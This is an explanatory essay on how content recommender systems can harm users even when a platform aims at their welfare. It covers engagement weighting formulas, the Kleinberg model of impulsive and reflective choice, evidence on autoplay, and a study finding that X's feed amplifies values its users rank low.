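# Why content recommender systems can harm users even when the platform's objective is aligned with user welfare

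## What it means for a platform to be aligned with its users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user from a large pool. Social media feeds, music and video services, news sites and online shops all use one. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query, so it can show content as soon as a person opens the app. Critics have blamed these systems for compulsive use, poor mental health, political polarisation and the spread of false news. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) found mixed evidence on several of these charges in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis by researchers from universities, civil society and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify.

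Some researchers now argue, mostly on theoretical grounds, that a recommender can harm users even when the platform aims to benefit them. The usual explanation for such harm is that companies build recommenders to earn money or hold attention, and harm users in the process. This suggests making the system pursue users' good instead, but if the researchers are right, that would not be enough to prevent harm.

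### How a recommender works

Most commercial recommender systems share the basic design that Stray and colleagues describe. The platform starts with a pool of items, sometimes billions, and removes those that break its rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure picks a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate, and the platform shows the user the top scorers, often after a final step that separates similar items. Bekavac and Mayer found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) that X, formerly Twitter, gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't.

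The score comes from predictions about behaviour. For each candidate, the model estimates how likely this particular user is to react in each of several ways. X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in the notes to its published code, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

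Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a reply, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Hostile reactions such as blocking have negative weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that a leaked TikTok document contains a formula of the same form, built from likes, comments, plays and expected playing time.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Twitter published its weights in 2023, the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* A reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes.

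Suppose the model gives a quarrelsome political post a 4% chance of a reply, 2% of a retweet and 5% of a like, and gives a friend's holiday photograph 1%, 1% and 40%. The political post scores 0.585 and the photograph 0.345, so the quarrel goes on top. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply cut to 5.0. If the other two weights stay where they were, the scores become 0.245 and 0.26, and the photograph wins. Nothing about the user has changed. (Reversals like this one are probably the exception. When Li and Gao applied the new weights to their sample of posts, the order hardly moved, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new.)

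The company records what the user does next and trains later versions of the model on it. X goes further than most platforms. It says it has dropped every hand-designed feature and relies on a model that works out relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. Recommendations therefore limit what people can react to, and those reactions shape the model's later predictions.

Engagement is the collective name for clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour during ordinary use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation can be weak. For instance, older people may read more slowly than younger ones, so a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction would overestimate how much they enjoyed an article.

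### The misalignment account

The usual explanation for why recommenders harm users is that the platform's objective differs from what is good for the user. On this view, a recommender that effectively raises profit or engagement will harm the user's interests wherever they conflict with that goal, and a more effective recommender will harm them more.

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it weighted each one five times as heavily as an ordinary thumbs-up. Milli and colleagues cite internal evidence that linked the high weight on the angry face to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Money also seems to affect which fixes companies consider possible. DiResta and Kramer (2026) recount in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. It then agreed to new features for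 teenagers when nearly every US state attorney general confronted it.

There is also experimental evidence that changing the objective can help, at least when people's preferences are known beforehand. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) first elicited people's preferences and then gave them choice tasks with personalised recommendations. People chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm optimised only the user's utility.

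Profit does not fully explain why recommenders harm users. Stray and colleagues note that in many settings optimising content does not translate directly into revenue. A subscription service needs people to stay for months, an advertising-funded one often uses separate systems to choose the content and the advertisements, and some news publishers do not run their recommenders to make money. The company's motive is also unclear in some of the best-known cases. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking weights as part of a move to a metric it called "meaningful social interactions", and the head of BuzzFeed warned that the change was making divisive content go viral. The damage would look much the same from outside whether Facebook was seeking comments for commercial reasons or wanted people to have better conversations and mistook quarrels for them.

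### Aligned aims and aligned targets

Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* that aligning a platform's objective with user utility is not sufficient to avoid negative impacts on users. Judging this claim requires distinguishing two meanings of "aligned".

A platform's aim is aligned with its users when it wants them to be better off, though it may optimise an imperfect measure of their welfare. Even if everyone at the company sincerely shares that aim, the system receives only clicks and viewing times. Imagine 100 listeners, of whom 70 love pop and 30 love jazz, and a signal that identifies each person's taste correctly 60% of the time. On average, the signal will mark 18 of the jazz lovers and 28 of the pop lovers as jazz lovers. Following the signal pleases 60 people, while ignoring it and playing pop to everyone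 pleases 70. A platform that wants to please as many people as possible will therefore play only pop, and the 30 jazz lovers will get nothing they like. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) analyses a richer problem of this kind, in which users belong to a majority or a minority and the platform observes their types through noise. When the noise is symmetric, recommendations are more concentrated than they would be under full information, and consumer welfare is more unequal.

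A platform has an aligned target when the quantity the system optimises is the user's utility. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out any misreading of what a click means. In the model of Dai and colleagues, each item carries a loss that is higher the less a given user gets from it, and the system is designed to keep the total loss close to that of the best single item in hindsight. The system still has to learn these losses, and it observes one only when the user visibly reacts. The paper proves that different learning algorithms can all do well by this target yet differ in how often they show content that provokes reactions. If that content is incendiary, or comes mostly from people who resemble the user, the result may be a nastier platform or a more polarised public.

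A company can realistically hope to give a recommender a number for how much a given item is worth to a given user, and most proposals for "aligning" feeds amount to improving that number. Whether a perfect version of it would be enough is a practical question. The harms that Dai and colleagues have in mind go beyond how much a user likes an item, and affect communities, platforms and society. A sceptic will say that any harm outside the utility being optimised is a sign of misalignment, because a properly aligned target would have included it. That is true by definition if alignment means pursuing everything that matters to everybody, over all time and with full knowledge, but no engineer can build a system to that definition.

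### The ideal recommender

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a paper by three researchers at Google, describes a case in which alignment would be enough. It calls this case the "omniscient, omnipotent, benevolent recommender" and uses it as a deliberately unrealistic starting point.

In their model, users and items are points in the same abstract space, and a user's utility from an item measures how well the two points match, for example by the dot product u · c of user u and creator c. (Each creator makes one item, so c stands for both.) Omniscience means that the system knows all these values exactly, that tastes don't change, and that the estimates hold for items nobody has made yet. The best policy is then to show each user the item with the highest u · c, regardless of what the system shows other users.

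An omnipotent system can also make any creator produce anything. It can therefore look for the arrangement of creators that gives users the highest total utility, much as a planner might place a fixed number of clinics around a city. Users' outcomes are then no longer independent, because moving a creator closer to some users takes the creator away from others.

A benevolent platform in this sense maximises its users' total utility, which can leave some users with nothing. Suppose nine people want cooking videos, one wants chess videos, and the only creator can make just one kind. Total utility is highest when the creator makes cooking videos, so the chess player gets nothing. Boutilier and colleagues list this indifference to fairness among the reasons the objective is untenable. They add that it ignores creators' utility, and that people get value from using a service over a long period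 rather than from one match at a time.

Real systems depart from the ideal in several ways, each of which can harm users. For each one, the table lists the assumption that fails and whether the harm could still occur if the platform had an aligned target.

| Assumption in the ideal | What happens in practice | Route to harm | Possible with an aligned target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' wants are known | The platform infers them from behaviour | Misreading behaviour | No |
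| Feedback is complete | Some content draws visible reactions more often | Learning from uneven feedback | Yes |
| Feedback is complete | People can react only to what the system shows them | Retraining on data the system helped to create | Yes, if the system must learn utility from those reactions |
| Preferences are fixed | What people see affects what they come to want | Changing what users want | Yes |
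| Content is fixed, or the system controls it | Creators decide for themselves what to make | Changing what creators make | Yes |
| Users are isolated | One person's feed affects other people | Effects between users | Yes |

Misreading can cause harm only under the weaker version of the claim, in which the platform aims at user welfare but measures it badly. The other routes can cause harm under either version, which is why the stronger version is worth arguing about. A "yes" in the last column means only that the harm is possible in principle. Changing preferences fit awkwardly into this scheme, because once a feed can alter what a person wants, "the user's utility" could be measured by either the old wants or the new ones.

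### What counts as welfare

All of this assumes that there is a fact about how well off a user is. Researchers judge this by at least three standards, and they do not always say which.

The simplest standard for alignment with users is satisfying their preferences, usually on the assumption that their choices show what they want, known as revealed preference. A more demanding standard is satisfying their considered preferences, meaning what they want on reflection rather than what they do on impulse. Milli and colleagues, for example, define an item's true value as how the user would value it "upon reflection". One formal model represents the user as two minds, one impulsive and one reflective. The third standard is well-being, which psychologists measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". Stray and colleagues report little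 consensus on how to define well-being, and they list optimising for it over months or years as an open problem.

These standards can easily conflict. Someone who scrolls until one in the morning has chosen every video, but may wish the next day that they had gone to bed. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design* uses a similar case to criticise technology companies. Its scroller acts on an immediate preference, but might not include scrolling in any description of a good life. A person may also decide, on reflection, to follow a distant war closely, and feel worse every day for doing it. A feed that supplies the news respects their considered preference but lowers their measured well-being.

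Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and if research indicates that dieting videos are bad for such people. They ask whether the platform may, or must, override the user's stated wish to see the videos. The platform could call itself aligned with the user whether it showed the videos or withheld them.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the field has no theory for settling such questions. They write that, in the dominant story in the research literature, a recommender estimates what users prefer and then recommends items that are good for them. This story justifies the system by its effect on welfare, measured by the satisfaction of preferences. It depends on linking choices to preferences and preferences to welfare, but Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent account of how the three are related. In their view,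 most work relies instead on outdated economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. If they are right, an "aligned target" is well defined inside a mathematical model, where the modeller defines utility, but much less so on a working platform. This is a reason for care in applying results from models to platforms. It does not support the hope that alignment will be sufficient, since it leaves unclear what the platform would be aligning to.

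### What would count as evidence

Almost everything researchers have measured comes from platforms that optimise largely for engagement. Such evidence can show that a mechanism exists. Leaked Facebook documents, for example, record that political parties in Europe felt a ranking change had forced them to "skew negative" in their posts. If the parties were right, creators do adapt to a recommender, but they might have adapted just as readily to a ranking that tracked users' utility by becoming more civil.

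It is often hard to establish that the recommender itself harmed users. In one experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks reported better subjective well-being. But they had given up the whole service, including their friends' posts, and most studies of this kind cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the rest of the service. Habit formation doesn't prove that the recommender is responsible either, since researchers have found broadcast television, which isn't personalised, addictive in a similar sense.

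Looking inside a recommender is of limited help in judging whether it is aligned. Bekavac and Mayer observe that audits from outside can show that a recommender behaves in a certain way without showing why. Of the 176 algorithm audits covered by a 2025 review, only one examined source code, and that code was not a recommender's. Bekavac and Mayer audited a repository of about 615,000 lines and found 13 places where X's live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not released. With gaps like these, an outsider cannot say exactly what the system optimises, let alone whether it is aligned.

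Li and Gao used a simulation to test how changing a platform's ranking rules would affect what users see. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 ways of setting the weights. About 74% of them worsened the gap in exposure between low-credibility and high-credibility sources. The most obvious fix, counting only replies and quote posts and ignoring likes and retweets, narrowed the gap only slightly. It achieved 6.9% of the reduction produced by a rule that lowers a post's score unless the model predicts that it will draw enough replies and quotes. However, the simulation relies on records of people using a feed ranked by engagement, so it has to assume how they would behave on a differently built platform.

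A theorem can show that harm is possible even when a platform's objective is aligned with user welfare, because the modeller stipulates the objective, but it cannot show that any real platform meets its other assumptions. A convincing case therefore needs both a model in which an aligned platform still harms users and measurements showing that the feature that causes the harm in the model, such as uneven feedback or creators who chase exposure, is present on real platforms and large enough to matter.

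## When behaviour misreports what users want

Even a well-meaning platform has to judge what its users want mostly from what they do. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) shows how little a single action can reveal. Someone scrolling through a feed skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. They may like such videos and want more. The video may have caught their eye even though they think watching either kind is a waste of time. They may have watched it because they hated it, or not watched it at all because their spouse started talking to them. The system records twelve seconds in every case and will probably recommend similar videos.

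As Brown notes, the economist Amartya Sen made the general point in the 1970s that behaviour does not always show what a person wants. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that overlooks this. The platform's only goal is to maximise its users' utility, so it is aligned in the sense used above, but it cannot observe utility. It sees only how long people stay, takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, and chooses content accordingly. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

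### Two systems in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues treat each user as a combination of two decision-makers: an impulsive "system 1" that reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective "system 2" that looks ahead. The names come from psychology, but they borrow only this contrast from the psychological theory. They always use "utility" to mean system 2's utility, which is close to the standard of considered preferences.

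The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as the user still wants to be there.
- **W** is the outside option, meaning what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. Every item costs the user W.
- **q** is the content's span: the probability, after each item, that the user on reflection still wants more. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to system 2.
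- **p** is the content's "moreishness", the quality that makes people reach for another potato chip. It is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session then has a wanted part, which lasts until the user has had enough, and an overrun. The user sees one wanted item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each brings a net gain of v − W, so the wanted part is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average. Moreishness doesn't affect this value, because the user would have carried on anyway.

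If the last wanted item did not appeal to system 1, the user leaves at once and there is no overrun. With probability p it did appeal, and they see at least one more item. With probability p² they see at least two more. The expected overrun is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p) items. These have no value to system 2 and still cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

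expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The overrun makes the session longer and the user worse off. Both formulas apply only if the user visits. In the model, people can estimate what a visit will be worth to them, and they stay away if the estimate is negative.

### The same session length, different welfare

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The first four rows of the table show what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes. The last row describes different content, with no moreishness but a longer span.

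| Moreishness p | Span q | Wanted items | Overrun | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform moving down the first four rows sees its average session double and will think it is doing well. At p = 5/6, the user gains nothing from visiting. If the content becomes any more moreish, they quit, and session length drops from ten to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues link this to people who go "cold turkey" and announce that they are deleting their accounts. They note, as a familiar observation rather than a finding, that such people are often among the heaviest users.

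In the last two rows, the average session is ten items long. One user gains 10 from it and the other gains nothing, but the platform cannot distinguish the two users by their average session length.

An analyst could learn more from the full distribution of session lengths than from the average alone. Single-item sessions make up 10% of the total in the last row and only about 3% in the row above. But p and q affect session length in exactly the same way, so no amount of session-length data could detect a swap of their values. For content with v = 4, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 give an average session of six items and a utility of 14. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the distribution of session lengths is identical, but utility is 2.

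The result does not depend much on how interest runs out. Kleinberg and colleagues also analysed a version in which interest fades gradually, with each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Users behave in a broadly similar way, except that session length no longer rises smoothly with moreishness. It rises, drops and rises again, because a user who expects to get stuck leaves at an earlier opportunity.

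### Content manifolds

A platform cannot adjust p, q or v directly. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic, length or format, and each selection has some combination of moreishness, span and value that the platform cannot see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations a content manifold. (A manifold is, roughly, a curve or surface inside a larger space, which here has one dimension for each of the three quantities.) When the platform changes what it shows, it moves along the manifold but observes only the change in session length.

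Whether users benefit depends on the direction in which the platform changes its content. In the paper's first example, maximising engagement is the right thing to do because the content has no moreishness and the platform can raise span and value together. If span (q) rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and value (v) from 2 to 2.1, sessions lengthen from 5 items to 10 and utility rises from 5 to 11.

In another example, only moreishness can change, as in the first four rows of the table. The content with the longest sessions then gives the user zero utility (Proposition 3.1), because the user keeps visiting as long as utility is above zero, and a little more moreishness makes the visits longer. A platform that seeks longer sessions will therefore increase moreishness until utility reaches zero, even though it is trying to maximise utility and earns nothing from the extra time.

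Most content probably lies somewhere between these extremes. A very funny clip may be harder to put down and also more enjoyable on reflection. The paper's remaining example allows for this by letting value rise with moreishness, so that v = v₀ + αp. Proposition 3.2 states that the user is best off with some moreishness but not the maximum, while the longest sessions again leave them with nothing. (The proof adds a condition. Unless α is greater than W(1 − q), the gain in value is too small to pay for the overrun, and the best content has no moreishness at all.)

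With v₀ = 2, α = 0.8 and the same W and q as before, user utility is highest at p = 0.5, where sessions last 6 items and utility is 6. At p = 0, both are 5. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.9, where they last between 13 and 14 items and utility is zero. A platform that raises average session length from 5 to 6 by increasing p has helped its users, but if it keeps increasing p, utility falls back to 5 and then to zero while average session length continues to rise.

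Kleinberg and colleagues then prove that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, either the most engaging content is more moreish, or it has a longer span but a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Because of this second possibility, even people with perfect self-control can do badly on a platform that maximises their time there. Suppose that p is zero throughout. A concise tutorial with v = 3 and q = 0.8 holds the viewer for 5 items and gives them a utility of 10, while a padded one with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 holds them for 10 items and gives them a utility of 5.

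Raising engagement raises welfare, or nearly does, when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, because longer sessions must then come mainly from longer span. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much users can lose in these conditions. If p is never above 0.1, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for the user gives sessions of 10 items, then maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.2, from roughly 10. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and very moreish content to junk food.

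Courts and regulators face the same difficulty when they try to decide which product features are addictive. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, points out that some features make people want to restrict their future use, while others are simply entertaining. Both kinds may increase the time people spend.

### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

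Some design decisions also change moreishness. Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, makes system 2 less likely to regain control, so in the model it raises p and lengthens sessions. Introducing it may also help identify moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if a platform introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

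The first part of this has experimental support. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 American Netflix users to turn autoplay off or leave it on for 10 to 17 days. Those who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They paused for about 24 seconds longer between items, but the time between sessions did not change. This is what one would expect if autoplay works by removing the moment when a viewer might decide to stop.

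It is less clear whether the lost minutes were viewing beyond what participants had intended. Participants were divided on whether autoplay's effects outweighed its convenience, though they gave their opinions without knowing the results. The researchers also excluded anyone who had ever switched autoplay off, which presumably removed some of the people who disliked it most.

Breaks work in the opposite direction. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a feed drawn at random from several sources behaves as if it had the weighted average of their moreishness, span and value. A reminder to take a break can therefore be treated as an item with almost no moreishness or value but a long span, since it does nothing to satisfy the user's appetite for content. If one item in ten is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q close to 1, sessions in the row of the table where p was 0.8 shorten from 9 items to about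 8.1 (counting the breaks), and utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. In the row where p was zero, the user was already going to leave on time, so the same breaks reduce utility from 5 to about 4.4.

The number of choices on the screen is a less obvious case. Some services let the user pick the next item from several suggestions, each with a thumbnail or headline. More suggestions give system 2 a better selection, but each one is another chance to catch system 1's attention. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten.

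A platform that chose the number of suggestions by testing their effect on session length would therefore tend to offer too many, as it does in most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed. They also found that a longer list can make users so wary of getting drawn in that they stay only for very good content, and so consume less but benefit more. In that case, the same test could lead the platform to offer too few.

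### Whether system 2 is the true self

The argument depends on counting the overrun as a loss. Kleinberg and colleagues call system 2's preferences the user's "actual" preferences, and they acknowledge that they chose this perspective. One could instead say that the user has two sets of preferences and that neither has special authority.

Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to argue for siding with system 2. On this view, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Addicts who want to quit but fail are, in this sense, not true to themselves. Recommenders that rely on clicks and viewing time work against these endorsed desires because they cannot detect them.

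But Brown also accepts that reflective desires are partly constructed. An unhappy lawyer may not realise she wants to be a painter until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. If the question helped create the desire, there may have been no settled preference to discover beforehand.

Reflection can also be wrong. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) notes that in familiar, predictable situations, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially. Someone who laughs at silly clips after a hard day and disapproves the next morning may be feeling guilt rather than showing better judgement.

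The model assigns no value to the user's enjoyment during the overrun, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. If that enjoyment were worth exactly W per item, moreishness would be harmless, and utility would be 5 in each of the first four rows of the table. Session length would still be a bad guide to welfare, since it would double while utility stayed the same. The platform would be right to want longer overruns only if impulsive enjoyment were worth more than the outside option.

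Mullainathan and Ludwig have since moved to a different standard. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), written with colleagues, the goal is the choice a person would have made after carefully considering all the information available at the time. A snap decision can meet this standard if it matches that choice. The paper suggests giving a small random sample of users more information and other suggestions to test whether they change their choices. People who have already reached their considered judgement should be less likely to change. The test would need care, since people who are stubborn or not paying attention would also pass it.

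### Whether users know what a visit will cost them

Users in the model need an accurate idea of how much they will gain from a visit, though they don't need to know p, q or v. Those who expect to lose stay away, so nobody in the model ends up with less than zero, however badly the platform chooses.

Real people seem to be worse at this. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports evidence from a randomised experiment that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, and a 2026 brief by the same economists reports that participants consistently underestimated their own future use. Suppose p is 0.9 in the example above, but the user believes it is 0.8. They expect to gain 1 from a visit, but on average they see 14 items, nine of which are overrun, and lose 4. Since they keep making the same mistake, they keep coming back. The platform records longer sessions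 and no departures.

The model is too optimistic on this point, and relaxing the assumption makes the harm worse. People may still be better off with the service than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of their participants' social media use, but they stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get substantial value from it. The same can happen in the model, where at p = 0.8 the user still gains overall even though four of the nine items are overrun.

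### Whether the platform could learn more

The platform in the model has very little information, but real companies record much more than session length. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss several ways to use the extra data.

One is to count visitors as well as minutes. People differ in what else they could be doing, so they have different values of W. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a person visits content with no moreishness if their W is below 2. At p = 0.5 the limit falls to about 1.7, and at p = 0.8 to about 1.1. As the content becomes more moreish, the people with the best alternatives leave, while those who remain stay longer. If sessions lengthen and the number of users falls, the platform has a warning that average session length alone would not have given it. (It only works if people notice what their visits are costing them.)

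*The Inversion Problem* recommends comparing more and less automatic behaviours. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading to the end or commenting may take more. If a type of content gets many clicks but few deliberate responses, the platform should be cautious about treating the clicks as a sign that users want it. This seems sensible, although comments are a doubtful example of deliberate behaviour, given the complaints about divisive posts when Facebook gave interactions more weight in 2018. The paper acknowledges that even a less biased measure is still biased.

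Collecting more of the same data would not solve the problem. Ludwig and colleagues explain that ordinary recommenders rest on the implicit assumption that people's mistakes average out to zero once the system accounts for the person and the type of choice. If they did, a larger sample would bring the platform closer to the truth. But overrun always makes sessions too long, so more data makes the platform's estimate of how long users want to stay more precise but still too high.

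The model proves that platforms cannot infer what users want from session length alone, and that to learn more they need either other kinds of data or correct assumptions about how behaviour relates to preference. Later models add some of what this one omits. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) separates the enrichment users want from the temptation that drives their choices, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers users who deliberately engage less to steer the algorithm.

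### A platform with nothing to sell

The problem arises in the model without any profit motive, so changing who runs the platform would not remove it. A charity that ranked posts by how long people stayed would make the same mistakes as a company. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a feed according to its owner's past activity. The plug-in has no advertisers or shareholders, but without further information it too can only promote whatever its owner engages with most.

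*The Inversion Problem* makes a similar point with an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The manufacturer earns nothing from the food and wants only for people to like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it to friends. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has always managed it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because these disappear quickly, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. In the end, the owner is not sure whether the pantry is worth having.

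A platform's motives still affect how it responds to overrun. A charity might spend money on surveys and accept shorter sessions if they left people better off, while a company that sells advertising has a reason not to look for overrun too carefully. Kleinberg and colleagues do not deny that profit may be a large part of the problem with real platforms, but they argue that even someone who believes this needs a model of how users behave, because otherwise it is hard to say which practices to regulate.

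### Lerman's "functional misalignment"

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) reaches similar conclusions without a formal model. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals that the predictions should serve. The misalignment is "functional, not intended", because the systems work as designed. Lerman attributes it to three mechanisms: behavioural data that over-represent fast, emotional reactions; feedback loops between users and algorithms; and collective effects that emerge across millions of people.

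Lerman and *The Inversion Problem* agree almost completely on how to interpret behaviour. Both hold that actions are a biased guide to what people want and that harm does not require bad intentions. Lerman argues that neither more data nor more accurate prediction will help, since a system that predicts engagement perfectly is still pursuing engagement. *The Inversion Problem* had already said that these improvements are not enough. Lerman credits that paper with formalising the problem, so to that extent "functional misalignment" is a new label for a known difficulty.

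The label also covers more than the earlier work did, which is a drawback because misread behaviour, feedback loops and collective effects are different problems with different remedies. An aligned target would rule out only misread behaviour. Lerman is also less careful about when engagement works. The 2022 model identifies conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless, whereas Lerman treats engagement as systematically biased and offers no way to tell when maximising it would harm users.

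In the model, impulsive reactions matter because they prolong sessions. Lerman argues that they are also more frequent and more consistent from person to person, and therefore easier to predict, so an algorithm trained for accuracy will favour them even if it isn't designed to prolong sessions. If that is right, the bias would affect systems that optimise likes or shares as much as those that optimise time. Lerman supports the claim with general psychology and with research on how people fall back on mental shortcuts when overloaded with information. A direct test would compare how well a recommender predicts people's quick reactions with how well it predicts their considered ratings of the same posts.

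## Evidence that engagement and users' values diverge

If behaviour were a reliable guide to what people want, a feed built on it would favour what they say they care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active users in the United States, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which shows posts X selects for them.

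The study used a list of 19 basic human values drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses the same values to rerank people's feeds.)

### What X amplified

The researchers looked at which posts from the accounts each participant followed were promoted by X into the "For You" feed. They then used a regression to estimate how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion. Because the 19 values overlap, the main analysis condensed them into four underlying dimensions, then used the results to calculate an estimate for each value. Every post came from an account the participant had chosen to follow, so the estimates reflect X's ranking rather than participants' decisions about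 whom to follow.

X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and to hold back posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. The researchers compared this pattern with each participant's own priorities using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose someone ranks five values in the order caring, tolerance, achievement, tradition, security, and X amplifies them in the order achievement, security, tolerance, caring, tradition. The correlation is −0.2, a mild disagreement.

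The actual correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, averaging −0.150 across all participants. For the posts available from followed accounts, it was +0.302. People had chosen sources that broadly shared their values, and X's selection from those sources leaned slightly against those values. In a preregistered replication, the figures were −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The result for Democrats therefore looks fairly reliable, but there is little evidence that X's ranking went against Republicans' values.

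A negative correlation does not mean that X picks posts to match each user's dislikes. If the ranking showed every user fewer posts about caring, it would correlate poorly with the values of anyone who puts caring first. People also do not necessarily want a feed that mirrors their values. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are saying.

### Why replies may matter so much

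To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension recorded their feeds. They calculated the same kind of correlation for each type of reaction:

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
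| Posts X amplified (main study) | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well, but replies did not. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary of the research, overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most of the engagement in the study was with content they agreed with.

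Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but one reply was worth 27 likes in the formula Twitter published in 2023. Suppose a user reacts to 1,000 posts, with 68 replies and 932 likes. At the 2023 weights, the replies contribute 918 points and the likes contribute 466. If the reply weight falls to 5.0, as in X's 2026 figures, and the like weight stays the same, the replies still contribute 340 points. These totals are rough because X applies its weights to predicted reactions and may have used different weights in 2024, but they show how a small and unrepresentative part of someone's behaviour could dominate their feed.

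Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop. A Democrat sees a post that offends them and replies to object. X's model learns that such posts draw replies from this user and shows more of them, which leads to more objections. The study measured which values X amplified and which posts people replied to, but it did not track whether anyone's feed changed after they replied. The researchers call for causal tests with more data. The study had 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, so the finding about replies rests on roughly 65 of them, divided between the parties.

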